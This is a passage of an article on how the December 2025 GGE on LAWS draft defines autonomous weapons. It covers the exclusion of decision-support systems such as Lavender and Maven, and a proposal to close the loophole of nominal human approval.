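Even a binding treaty might not have covered the attacks in Gaza or Minab. The experts' December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Sari explains that some delegations wanted a broader definition to avoid loopholes, while others feared that it would cover weapons they already used lawfully. The June draft kept the requirement that a weapon perform all three functions, and excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine its specific target. That leaves out decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven. Critics of the definition point out that a weapon could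 fall outside it even if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice. A state could then escape the rules by adding a twenty-second approval. Sari would close this loophole by defining selection to include finding and ranking targets as well as the final approval. Decision-support systems would still fall outside the definition, because they do not fire anything themselves.
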